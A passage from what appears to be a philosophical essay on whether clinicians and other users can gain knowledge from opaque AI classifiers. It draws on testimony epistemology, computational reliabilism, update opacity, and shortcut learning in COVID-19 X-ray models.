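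Fricker and Paul Faulkner reject such verdicts because they think anyone who relies on a speaker takes the speaker to know. Henry's belief would then rest partly on a falsehood, which in their view prevents it from being knowledge. Graham and Bachman answer that people can sometimes reach knowledge through a falsehood. A host who miscounts 31 guests as 32 can still know that 40 chairs are enough. The objection would not apply to the clinician's belief anyway, because the clinician need not take the classifier to know anything.

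Other defenders say that Henry is using Bertha's words as a sign, as one might use the behaviour of animals to predict the weather. Both sides agree that people can know things from such signs, whatever the source believes, if they have learned that the sign goes with the fact. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, answers that Henry has learned no such thing about Bertha and believes her just as he would believe an ordinary honest speaker.

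Graham seems right about Henry, but even the defenders of the necessity principle allow that a clinician can know a diagnosis from a label, though only if she has good evidence that the labels go with the disease. So even if the principle is true, people can learn from a source without beliefs, such as a machine, but they need evidence about it that a hearer may not need about a speaker.

Lackey and Graham both conclude that reliability matters and the speaker's knowledge does not, but Lackey means the reliability of the speaker's statement and Graham means the reliability of the hearer's understanding of it. In one of Graham's examples, Alan sees blue things as yellow and also uses the word "blue" to mean yellow. When he tells a friend on the telephone that the skies over Malibu are blue, he is asserting that they are yellow. The friend takes the word in its ordinary sense and believes they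 are blue. Graham thinks the friend knows this, although nobody has asserted it. Some philosophers would not call this testimonial knowledge, but if Graham is right, it is still knowledge. Graham's account extends to classifiers more easily than Lackey's because it does not require the source to believe or assert anything.

### Picking the one that works

The sufficiency principle fails if a speaker can know something and tell a hearer, yet the hearer does not come to know it. George's friend was such a hearer when he heard about the Bordeaux. In Christopher Peacocke's example, Mary sometimes looks out of the window to see whether it is raining, and sometimes consults an astrological table with the curtains drawn. Today she looked, so she knows that it is raining. A friend she tells by telephone does not come to know this, because she would have spoken just as confidently after consulting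 the table. A weather app has the same fault if it shows a live reading when it has a connection and an old one when it does not, and the user cannot tell which it is showing.

Goldman imagined a box of thermometers in which only one works and the rest are stuck at 98°F. Someone happens to pick the working one, and it correctly reads 98°F. Goldman thinks this person does not know their temperature, even though nothing is wrong with the thermometer they used. They would have believed the same thing if they had picked any of the others, whatever their temperature was.

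Graham constructed a similar case with newspapers. Plotters in a small country force the reporters to write that the president has been assassinated, whether or not it happens. One reporter, Andy, will print only the truth. The assassination succeeds, and Andy sees and reports it. Jenny happens to pick up his newspaper and believes his report. Andy knows that the president is dead, and would not have written the report if it were false. Graham thinks that Jenny does not know it, because she would have believed any of the other newspapers too.

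Graham explains the difference with light bulbs. Bulb C comes on only when bulb A is on, and C then turns on bulb D. If another bulb, E, can also turn on D, then C guarantees that A is on but D does not. Andy's report is like C, since it guarantees that the president is dead. Jenny's understanding of what she has read is like D, since a false report in another newspaper would have given her the same understanding. This is why Graham requires the hearer's understanding, and not only the speaker's report, to carry the information.

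Jenny is like a user who happens to pick the one good predictor among many bad ones. If a hospital's computer offers twenty classifiers, nineteen of which display "disease" for every scan, and a clinician opens the working one by chance, then on Graham's account the clinician does not know the diagnosis. Removing the other nineteen would solve the problem, as would having the clinician use only programs from an approved list, although neither would change the working classifier's accuracy. Graham notes that someone who would only ever read Andy's reports is in a different position from Jenny.

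Not everyone will accept this verdict. *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?*, a 2019 article, cites two kinds of situation in which a hearer's belief is not safe but intuitively counts as knowledge. People also learn things from sources they were lucky to find, such as the only witness to an accident. Graham could answer that the other passers-by would have admitted they saw nothing, whereas the other newspapers would have misled Jenny.

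It is less clear how long the bad predictors continue to matter. A clinician who opened the working classifier by chance might keep using it for a year out of habit. By then the clinician would not easily use any other, and so, on Graham's account, could apparently learn from it despite having no new reason to trust it. An externalist can accept that habit alone makes this difference. But this does not help anyone choose a classifier, because they cannot tell whether their choice is a lucky one.

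The surroundings can also make up for a poor source. In an example of Sanford Goldberg's, Frank empties the milk carton every morning and puts it back in the fridge. A guest sees the carton and tells her son that there is milk. She is right, because Frank forgot to empty it today, but she does not know that there is milk, because the carton is usually empty by then. Frank is in the kitchen and would have corrected her if there had been no milk. Goldberg argues that her son's belief is therefore safe, and that he knows there is milk. A radiologist who reviews every label and would correct a wrong one could protect the clinician in the same way. Graham and Bachman point out that the boy may not know until Frank has had a chance to speak. Likewise, the clinician may not know until the radiologist has seen the scan.

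Users can also contribute information that their source lacks. In another of Graham's cases, Susan sees Judy knock over a statue in a library. Susan does not know it was Judy, because Judy's twin Trudy is also at work nearby and Susan could not tell them apart. But Bill, who hears about it from Susan by telephone, was watching Trudy when he heard the crash, so he can know it was Judy. Similarly, a clinician who has examined the patient may be able to rule out a condition that the classifier confuses with the disease.

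Lackey thinks that a fault in the hearer can also prevent him from gaining knowledge from a good source. She describes a man who is incapable of distrusting a certain friend, whatever evidence he has against her. When the friend truthfully reports seeing an orca, Lackey holds that he does not come to know that she saw one. A clinician who would accept any label, even one that reported disease in an organ the patient no longer had, would be in the same position. Shieber doubts that hearers must always be sensitive to how reliable a source is. People often depend on networks like de Prony's and may have no way of judging what makes those networks reliable.

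### What the user of an instrument needs

Philosophers disagree about how much a user must know about an instrument to gain knowledge from it. Keith Lehrer held in 1995 that the user must accept that the instrument is trustworthy and be able to defend this against objections. On his view, two people may form a true belief from the same instrument, but only the one who understands it knows that the information is correct. He thought that someone wearing reading glasses need only trust their own eyes, while someone using a microscope must also accept the theory behind it, because it provides information they could not otherwise get.

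Whether the clinician can meet Lehrer's condition depends on what counts as a defence. A colleague might object that the classifier could be responding to an old scar. Nobody can explain how the classifier tells scars from the disease, but the clinician may be able to cite tests in which it rarely confused them. People can know things from an opaque classifier if test results are enough, but not if they have to accept a background theory, as with the microscope, because there is no theory of which features of a scan the classifier responds to. Lehrer did not say how much a person has to know about an instrument's inner workings.

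Ernest Sosa's 2006 account required much less understanding. Wright (2014), in *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, quotes his example of the gauges in a modern car, which most drivers think of as little more than displays. Drivers rely on the fuel gauge, and so show that they assume it is reliable, but they do not infer the fuel level from a belief that it is. Sosa did require the gauge itself to be reliable, built and placed so that it would not easily give a false reading.

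Sosa thought that testimony gives us a kind of instrumental knowledge, because we have no direct access to other people's minds and must use language as an instrument to find out what they think. He also thought that we need some rational basis for trusting a gauge, but not for trusting our eyes, which evolution has given us. Experience provides that basis, and the more people use an instrument, the more support they gain for relying on it.

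Using an instrument provides this support only if the user discovers its mistakes. A driver whose gauge reads too high will sooner or later run out of petrol. But a clinician may read hundreds of a classifier's labels without learning what happened to the patients, and so not find out whether the classifier is reliable.

Freiman and Miller object that Sosa overlooks how people make instruments reliable, and they cite Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early thermometers that worked on different principles agreed at 0°C and 100°C but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists used background theory to identify possible causes of the disagreement, adjusted the thermometers until they agreed better, and used the best ones as the standard for the next generation. Even standard time is a weighted average of several atomic clocks, because no clock keeps a perfectly stable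 rate.

This describes what the makers of thermometers had to do, and someone taking their own temperature need not repeat it. Small errors are not a serious problem for Sosa either, since a clock that is wrong by a fraction of a second will not easily mislead anyone about when to leave for work. Freiman and Miller also argue that people say too many false things for testimony to count as reliable. But the passage they quote from Sosa is about how reliably words reveal what a speaker thinks or says, not how often speakers are right.

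Chang's history suggests a difficulty with classifiers. Agreement between thermometers that work on different principles is good evidence that both are right, but two classifiers trained on the same scans may agree because they have learned the same mistake.

In 2009, Alan Millar appealed to acquired abilities, such as a driver's ability to recognise from a fuel gauge that the tank is half full. For Millar, the needle indicates that the tank is half full only if it is, and the petrol in the tank causes the needle to stand where it does. If the gauge is stuck, the driver only seems to recognise how much petrol there is. Lehrer would require the driver to have evidence that the gauge is reliable, but Millar does not.

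Millar admitted that it is puzzling how people can be entitled to take an indicator to show what it in fact shows. The puzzle is worse with the classifier. Anyone who can read will recognise the word "disease" on the screen. Recognising from the screen that the patient has the disease takes a further ability, which the clinician can have only if the label depends on the disease in the right way. Practice might improve this ability, for instance by teaching the clinician which kinds of scan cause false alarms. But a clinician who lacked the ability could feel just as skilled.

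A clinician who knew nothing about an infallible classifier could meet Dretske's conditions for knowledge on the first day of using it, but would probably not meet Lehrer's, Sosa's or Millar's.

### Taking someone's word

Wright objects to Sosa that people can respond to speakers in a way that makes no sense with instruments. If a con man says in a London accent that he comes from London, a hearer who believes it because of the accent is treating what he says as evidence. A hearer may instead rely on a speaker as drivers rely on their gauges, by assuming that what the speaker says is reliable. But a hearer can also take a speaker's word for it, which for Wright means believing on the assumption that the speaker has justification. If asked how they know, the hearer can then refer the questioner to the speaker. "Speakers know things, where instruments do not," Wright wrote in a passage that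 Freiman and Miller quote. Instruments have no justification for anything, so nobody can coherently take an instrument's word.

Wright thinks that how a hearer responds to testimony determines what justifies the hearer's belief. A patient who takes a doctor's word acquires the doctor's justification without needing to know what it is. Wright compares this to acquiring ancient coins from a collector, who can hand over only what is in the collection. He concludes that reliability cannot fully explain how testimony justifies beliefs.

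If Wright is correct, people and instruments differ in the justification they can provide, but it does not follow that they differ in whether they can provide knowledge. Suppose two patients hear the same diagnosis from the same careful doctor, and one takes the doctor's word for it while the other relies on the doctor as on a good thermometer. It would be odd to say that only one of them knows. The cases of Mary and Bertha also suggest that when a speaker has only one of reliability and justification, the hearer's knowledge depends on reliability. Mary has excellent justification for saying that it is raining, but a friend who takes her word does not know it. Henry seems to know that there is a deer when he takes Bertha's word for it, even though she has no justification for saying so. Wright allows that reliability sometimes justifies a hearer's belief, so his objection leaves room for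 knowledge from instruments.

He has identified a real difference in trust. A patient who took a doctor's word can later ask for the doctor's reasons, and can blame the doctor if there were none. A clinician cannot hold the classifier to account in this way, and has to turn to the people who tested or approved it. If none of them can explain the label, the clinician has to answer for relying on it.

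The table sets out the main requirements of each account. Wright's row concerns justification, and the others concern knowledge.

| Account | Source | User | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Signal makes the fact certain | Information causes the belief | Channel conditions hold |
| Burge, on speakers | Rational speaker, with enough knowledge along the chain | Understands the message and has no stronger reason for doubt | No lucky accident makes the belief true |
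| Lackey | Reliable statement, with or without belief | Would respond to evidence against the speaker | Few unreliable speakers nearby |
| Graham | Need not believe or assert the fact | Justified belief, based on an understanding that carries the information | No misleading source that the user could easily have believed |
| Lehrer | Trustworthy instrument | Accepts that it is trustworthy and can defend this | No separate requirement |
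| Sosa | Would not easily deliver a falsehood | Has a rational basis from experience | Instrument suitably placed |
| Millar | The fact causes the reading | Has learned to recognise what the reading shows | Causal link intact |
| Wright, on taking someone's word | Speaker with justification | Assumes that the speaker has justification | No separate requirement |

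## Opaque computation: reliability in place of understanding

Philosophers of science encountered the clinician's problem in computer simulations before trained classifiers were common. Astronomers can write down equations for how a cluster of stars moves, but they have no formula that gives the solution. They use a program that starts from the stars' present positions, calculates where gravity will move each star in the next moment, and repeats this millions of times. The result only approximates the true solution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* notes that it can vary with the programming language or the machine. Astronomers cannot check every step, so it is unclear what justifies them in believing the positions the program predicts.

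### The dispute of 2009

In 2009 Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued that simulation was a new technology but raised no new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that it raised four, and opacity has been the most debated of them. He had already concluded in 2004 that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" (quoted in Durán 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*), but he did not work out there what should replace that insistence.

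Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, reports and largely agrees with Frigg and Reiss's reasoning. People can inspect both the equations and the method for approximating their solution, and with enough patience they could do the same calculations on paper. If scientists have good grounds for the equations, have programmed them correctly and can justify the method mathematically, it matters little that nobody can follow the computation as it runs.

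This is close to Burge's view of the four-colour program, and it seems right for a simulation whose equations and code people understand, but it does not help with the classifier. Humphreys thought that simulations were opaque because of their speed, and that one would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Slowing down the classifier would not make it transparent, since even people who can inspect all its numbers cannot say why they lead to a particular label.

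Julian Newman blamed opacity on poor software engineering, since programmers can find and correct errors more easily in a program made of well-designed modules. Durán and Formanek answered in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one module from people working on another so that nobody has to think about the whole program at once.

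### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek proposed that users need not follow the steps. They adapted Goldman's theory of justification into computational reliabilism, which holds that a person's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computer simulation. They borrowed Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A bad machine makes a good cup only by luck, but when a reliable machine makes one, the next cup is likely to be good too.

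They named four sources of reliability. The first combines verification, which checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation, which compares the program's results with measurements. The others are agreement between differently built models, the past successes and failures of the methods used, and expert knowledge. They thought expert knowledge rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

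Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to machine learning. On this version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm has a tendency to produce true outputs most of the time, which requires more than a good record so far. The "only if" is new, and it looks too strong. A reader who has done the algebra for Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is justified in believing it, even if most of Fable's other outputs are false. The definition works better for people who take an output on trust.

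Durán replaced the four sources with three kinds of "reliability indicator". They concern a program's technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into it, and whether the communities that use it accept or reject it. His model is the microscope, which people trust because its makers used the laws of optics, trained observers know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject their reports.

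Durán's claim that these indicators "confer" reliability is ambiguous. Careful programming and clean data help to make a classifier reliable, while a published test gives people a reason to think that its labels are usually true without changing how often they are true. Durán's lists mix the two kinds of indicator, which weakens his main example.

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph above a randomly chosen photograph from the other group. Durán misreads the score as meaning that about 95% of the labels were correct. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that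 the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing these labels, however accurate the network is, because the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime. This is an odd position for a reliabilist, because his own definition would make belief in the labels justified if they were true most of the time in the cases where people used them.

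A better explanation is that the score does not show this. About two in five of the people photographed were wanted or had convictions. Suppose the network correctly labels 90% of each group. About 85% of its "criminal" labels would be true in this collection, but only about 8% would be true in a population where one person in a hundred belongs to the "criminal" group. Nothing researchers know about crime gives reason to expect facial measurements to keep separating the two groups in new photographs, which is a further reason for doubt.

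### The classifier's indicators

The clinician's classifier does well on technical performance. It is right about 95% of ill patients and 98% of healthy ones, and we can suppose testers compared its labels with biopsies. Bad engineering would count heavily against it. Durán's example of bad engineering is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly, and its operators often could not understand the error messages.

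However, it is not clear which beliefs the classifier's good figures justify. At the hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, 97.9% of its labels are true, compared with 96.5% at the hospital where half of the patients have it. If we judge the classifier by how often its labels are true, it is slightly more reliable at the first hospital, even though more than half of its "disease" labels there are false. By Durán's definition, a clinician there would then be justified in believing a "disease" label that is probably false. To avoid this, we have to assess the "disease" labels separately. This is the generality problem again, because the definition leaves open how finely to divide the cases.

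The classifier does less well on built-in scientific knowledge. Durán compares two systems for finding drugs, one real and one imagined. Researchers used the real one, BenevolentAI, in 2020 to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. It linked diseases, genes and drugs in a graph based on research papers and biomedical data. The imagined system picks a drug merely by finding patterns in data. Durán thinks researchers should not believe the imagined system's output until they have related it to what they know about the disease and run some clinical trials.

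The classifier is more like the imagined system, because it learned from labelled scans and contains no theory of the disease. Specialists contributed some expert knowledge by labelling the scans and deciding what counted as a case. But such decisions may suit only the place where people made them. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. The mismatch shows that the system's success in American hospitals was not enough to establish that it would be reliable elsewhere, though it does not show whether the system or the local doctors were right.

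The remaining indicators come from other people's scrutiny. After the researchers proposed baricitinib, others warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the warning for patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. Similarly, radiologists at other hospitals could try the classifier, report the scans it gets wrong, and agree on which patients it suits.

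Durán does not say how to weigh these indicators when they conflict. At one point he calls both technical performance and built-in knowledge necessary, which would count against the classifier. Elsewhere he allows scientists to make up for missing theory by assessing the outputs afterwards. The second view is more plausible. If extensive tests show that the labels are usually true, the lack of a theory hardly justifies disbelieving every label, though it is a reason to test further, especially on unusual patients.

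### Norman and Truetemp

Suppose that the classifier is reliable but the clinician has never heard of any of these indicators. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a man whose clairvoyance is completely reliable on certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, but BonJour held that it is not justified, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

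Lehrer, who thought that the user of an instrument must be able to defend trusting it, later described a similar case. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the right figure, which he accepts without wondering where the thought comes from. When Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer held that Truetemp does not know it.

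A clinician who downloads an anonymous program, believes its labels for no reason, and happens to have found an excellent one is much like Norman. Most clinicians are better placed. They know a program produced the label and can ask who tested it, whereas Truetemp does not know there is anything to ask about. They also know that hospitals usually have some reason for installing the software they use. This gives them weak support for believing a diagnosis, but more than Norman has.

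Truetemp's device would do well on Durán's indicators. Its builder must have known a good deal about measuring temperature, and we can add that a laboratory tested it for years and published the results. But Truetemp has never heard of any of this, so it gives him no reason to trust his thoughts about the temperature. If Lehrer is right that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, then users must know something about the indicators. If Truetemp does know it, because his device is reliable, then users can have knowledge without knowing of any indicators.

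Durán and Formanek try to satisfy both sides. They first allow that a person can know something from a reliable simulation without having justified the method. But they object that Goldman's theory cannot explain why scientists verify and validate their programs, and they require a researcher who thinks a verification method is reliable to give reasons. Schmidt and Blatt therefore call Durán and Formanek's theory a hybrid of external and internal justification. A user who has such reasons is no longer like Norman, but relying on the reasons to make this difference concedes BonJour's point.

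The name "externalist" can hide this concession. Durán uses it because the justification comes from outside the algorithm, but the term usually concerns what the believer is aware of. Test results that the clinician has read are external in Durán's sense and internal in the usual one.

A reliabilist need not concede so much. Goldman suggested in 1979 that a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. He later argued that Norman could have reasoned that, if he were clairvoyant, he would have seen signs of it before. The same condition counts against a clinician who trusts a classifier without looking up its available test results if those results are poor, but not if they are excellent. If drivers can know how much petrol they have without investigating their gauges, there is some reason to say that the clinician whose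 classifier tested well knows too. But the condition is little help to clinicians deciding whether to trust a program, because they do not yet know what the test results would show.

Requiring reasons also leads to a regress. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of neighbourhood segregation that starts by placing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results. Researchers therefore need a reason to trust the generator, and then a reason to trust whatever method they used to test it. Durán and Formanek write that they cannot say where this chain ends.

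Burge's account lets the clinician accept the testing team's report without first proving that the testers are reliable, which suggests one place where the checking can stop. Schmidt and Blatt think that in practice most users will have to depend on certifiers, institutions that test systems by agreed standards.

Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", which describes a system's main parts, how they interact and the problems the developers expect. They take from Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, the point that we need some information about how a system works to understand where its errors might come from. Certifiers therefore need some transparency, although users can do without it.

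### Errors too rare to show in the statistics

Computational reliabilism tolerates occasional errors. In a 2020 lecture, Humphreys objected that some errors are so serious that a single one should make people stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it barely changes the statistics. If the classifier made one disastrous mistake in every 10,000 scans, its accuracy would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and a test on 300 scans would have about a 3% chance of including such a mistake.

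Durán illustrates the problem with the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a whole number no larger than 32,767. The velocity exceeded that limit, and the software failed. It had worked on Ariane 4 and in all the tests for Ariane 5, so it was reliable by a simple count of successes.

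Durán accepts that this is a serious challenge but denies that one grave error must end people's trust in a program. They should first run the program again in similar conditions to find out whether the error was random. If it does not recur, it may have been bad luck, and they can still regard the program as reliable.

If conditions have changed, he recommends suspending trust instead of giving it up. A face-recognition system may be reliable until people start wearing surgical masks, and become reliable again when they stop wearing them or when engineers adapt the system.

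People sometimes rely on the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did with accuracy in matching facial features, and must replace it once a better one is available to them. An indicator may also be missing. The program NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, and nobody had checked whether it could distinguish them. For such cases, Durán lets the relevant community override other indicators and has doctors check critical outputs against the patient's history.

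Few of the classifier's errors can be excused by running it again, because a trained classifier normally gives the same label each time it receives the same scan. Its mistakes therefore recur and count as systematic. Similarly, Ariane 5's second guidance unit ran the same software as the first and failed in the same way. Durán's other conditions mainly tell people when to withdraw their trust or limit it to certain cases. A better indicator would show Wu and Zhang that their network was unreliable, but it would not make the network reliable. Durán's advice is sensible, but following it means giving up the idea that reliability depends only on how often a system is right.

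Durán points out that Humphreys gave no way of telling these grave errors from ordinary ones, and leaves it to the relevant community to recognise them. An error can do great harm without being strange. If the classifier misses a faint early sign of the disease and the patient dies, the miss may still fall within the 5% error rate that the testers told everyone to expect. The miss may show that clinicians should have sought a second opinion, but it gives them little reason to change their estimate of how often the labels are true.

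If the classifier instead labels a blank image "disease", it harms nobody, but the label evidently depends on something other than the patient. Other labels, including correct ones, may depend on the same thing. Humphreys said that serious errors can undermine the belief that a source "truly knows what they are talking about". He seems right about strange errors like this one, which can undermine that belief however rare they are.

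### When the program changes

Past reliability is a good guide only while the program stays the same, and developers often update classifiers after releasing them. They have good reason to, since a classifier may become less accurate when a hospital replaces its record-keeping software, a different population moves into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis leads many more people to seek tests. But Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that updates create "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed the system's behaviour.

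In one of Hatherley's examples, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. Later, after an update, the doctor enters the same details for another patient and gets a completely different diagnosis. The doctor cannot assume that the newer diagnosis is better, because new training data sometimes make a system less accurate. Even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different system. Two hospitals that have each updated their copy on local data can also get different diagnoses from the same details on the same day.

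This makes it hard for a reliabilist to say which process the clinician's belief comes from. If each version is a separate process, a new version has no record of use. If all the versions are one process, its record may mostly come from versions that no longer exist. Durán could answer that maintenance is one of his indicators, so developers should test every version before they release it. Those tests would show how often the new version is right, but two versions with the same score can make different mistakes. If each mislabels 3% of scans and they never mislabel the same scan, they will disagree on 6% of scans.

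New tests also cannot replace what the clinician has learned from experience. Suppose that after a year the clinician has noticed that the classifier raises false alarms over old scars, and so checks those labels. If an update removes this fault and introduces another, the clinician will be checking the wrong scans. Hatherley reports research in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people and systems working together, until the people adjusted to the new version. As Schmidt and Blatt argue, the process that has to be reliable includes how users interpret the output. So an update that makes the classifier more accurate can still make the clinician's beliefs less reliable.

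Hatherley also doubts that computational reliabilism can help doctors decide what to do when they disagree with a system. The view suggests following whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the system, but often nobody knows which that is. The more reliable one may also differ depending on whether they are compared on the whole population, local patients or people with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison.

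### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, but argues that no familiar kind of justification explains why. A network's record on test cases is not enough, because training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also so common and varied that even a large test will miss many of them.

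Instruments seem to offer a better comparison. Some depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Once people have established the conditions in which such an instrument works, they can rely on the process without understanding it. Galileo, for example, improved his telescopes when nobody could properly explain how lenses bend light. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure, and users can trust them because somebody understands the principles behind it. Duede thinks a trained network is unlike both kinds. It produces its output by calculating a mathematical function rather than through a direct physical link to the world, and nobody knows what principles the function embodies.

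Duede thinks the comparison with experts fails too, because scientists can examine an expert's reasons. A physicist may believe a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof, but this is acceptable only because there is a proof that someone can assess. Even if a network has something like reasons for its output, nobody can assess them. The explanation methods Duede considered in 2022 estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different. Scientists do not normally have to work out a colleague's reasons this way.

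The argument about instruments is not convincing. A disease changes the patient's body, the scanner records the change, and the classifier turns the recording into a label. The classifier is therefore one link in a physical process that connects the disease to the label, like the electronics in a modern fuel gauge. It is also not unusual to rely on an instrument when nobody knows the principle behind it. By Duede's own account, people used litmus to detect acids for centuries before anyone had the concept of pH.

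Thermometers have a regularity that networks often lack. Mercury expands steadily, so someone who has tested a thermometer at 10°C and 30°C can be confident about its reading at 20°C. Someone who has tested a classifier can be less confident about its result for a scan that resembles two others it got right because, as Hatherley notes, a slight change in an image's lighting or orientation can produce an alarmingly wrong result. This difference is important, but it concerns how much a given number of tests can show.

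Duede also seems to expect too much of experts. An experienced radiologist may see that a scan looks wrong without being able to say exactly why, and colleagues may rightly trust this judgement because of the radiologist's record. Asking the radiologist to point to the worrying area often helps, but colleagues do not need complete reasons before trusting the judgement.

Others deny that opaque networks raise a new problem. Inkeri Koskinen argued that scientists normally deal with opacity by trusting colleagues who understand the parts they do not, and that nobody understands everything a network has learned. *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample from scientific practice. The case helps because biologists can determine a protein's shape in the laboratory and compare it with the prediction, even if nobody understands the network.

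Duede hopes that scientists will learn to justify relying on networks by experimenting on them, as they do on the natural world. This looks more like an extension of how people came to trust thermometers than a new kind of justification. Experiments on the classifier could give the clinician evidence that a test score does not. For instance, testers could add an old scar to the scans of healthy patients and see whether the label changes.

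## Predictions that are right for the wrong reason

In 2020, research groups built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, and many reported excellent results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, at the University of Washington, ran experiments on X-ray classifiers built in the usual way. They found, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise which collection an image came from.

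### The X-ray classifiers

The disease was new and X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so developers combined collections. According to Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the positive X-rays came from a collection on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and data, and the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding". A classifier could label every image correctly by recognising its source, without responding to the disease.

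Published studies usually described how to train a classifier but did not supply the trained program. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained hundreds of variants of a typical network. They tested the networks on held-back images from the same collections and on images from other hospital systems. The university's Allen School (2021) reports that performance stayed high on the first set and fell by half on the second. The team also trained classifiers on images from a single region, where they expected less confounding, but performance on outside images fell in the same way.

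To find out what the classifiers were responding to, the team made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team checked these findings by using a program to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The altered images usually fooled the original classifiers. Swapping the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray also showed that the classifiers' performance depended on the markers. Changing the network's design had little effect, but changing the data had a large one.

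Computer scientists call it shortcut learning when a program gets its training and test cases right by using a cue that goes with the answer in those cases but may not elsewhere. Careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of chest X-rays with programs that each respond to a single cue. In COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, such programs could tell positive from negative images by their sharpness or contrast. They could not do this in the other three collections, which medical professionals had curated, though those might contain other shortcuts.

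### Shortcuts in current predictors

Networks have continued to learn shortcuts since the pandemic. X-rays of patients with a disease often show a device for treating it, and a network can learn to detect the device instead of the disease. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also cites classifiers that used the cables of a heart monitor as a sign of atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. A clinician could see those cables, but other cues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that traces of a patient's sex, age or race can influence labels in chest X-rays, mammograms, and images of the eye and brain.

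Scientific predictors may have the same fault. Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, asked whether programs could predict a material's properties by inferring who had made it. Research groups specialise, so a material's composition may reveal its makers, and their record may suggest how well it performs. For each of five tasks, he trained one program to predict a property from a chemical description, a second to predict the authors, journal and year of publication from the same description, and a third to predict the property from the second program's predictions alone.

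The third program identified the most efficient tenth of solar-cell materials with 90.0% accuracy, and the ordinary predictor did so with 89.9%. This similarity is weak evidence, because nine materials in ten are outside the top tenth, so a program that always answered "no" would also score about 90%. Jablonka used a weaker baseline, random guessing in the right proportions, which would score about 82%. He acknowledges that the effect depends on the measure. His result for light-emitting molecules is better evidence, because the guesses about publication predicted the colour of the light better than the average did, though not as well as the chemical description. The guesses did not help predict battery capacity.

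Even a strong result of this kind shows only that a shortcut was available, not that the ordinary predictor used it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a large network for analysing tissue images. UNI's internal features identified the hospital an image came from with an AUC of 0.948. Zhang filtered the features until this fell to 0.579, near the 0.5 of random guessing. The AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the network's success did not require the hospital signal. The review warns that such filtering can also remove useful information, since one hospital may treat sicker patients than another.

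### The Blue Bus

Suppose a COVID-19 classifier relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders but is reliable in ordinary use. Vandenburgh grants that a clinician would be justified in believing its labels, because reliability is enough for justification on Goldman's theory. But he thinks the clinician may not know that a patient has COVID-19, even when the label is right. In his view, knowledge requires the right answer for the right reason, and this label depended partly on how the patient was standing.

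The case resembles the stopped clock, since the clinician has a justified belief that is true partly by luck. But Vandenburgh notices that the classifier's dependence on luck is built into the method, whereas the bad luck in the clock case lies in the surroundings. He therefore suggests also comparing the case to beliefs that rest purely on statistics.

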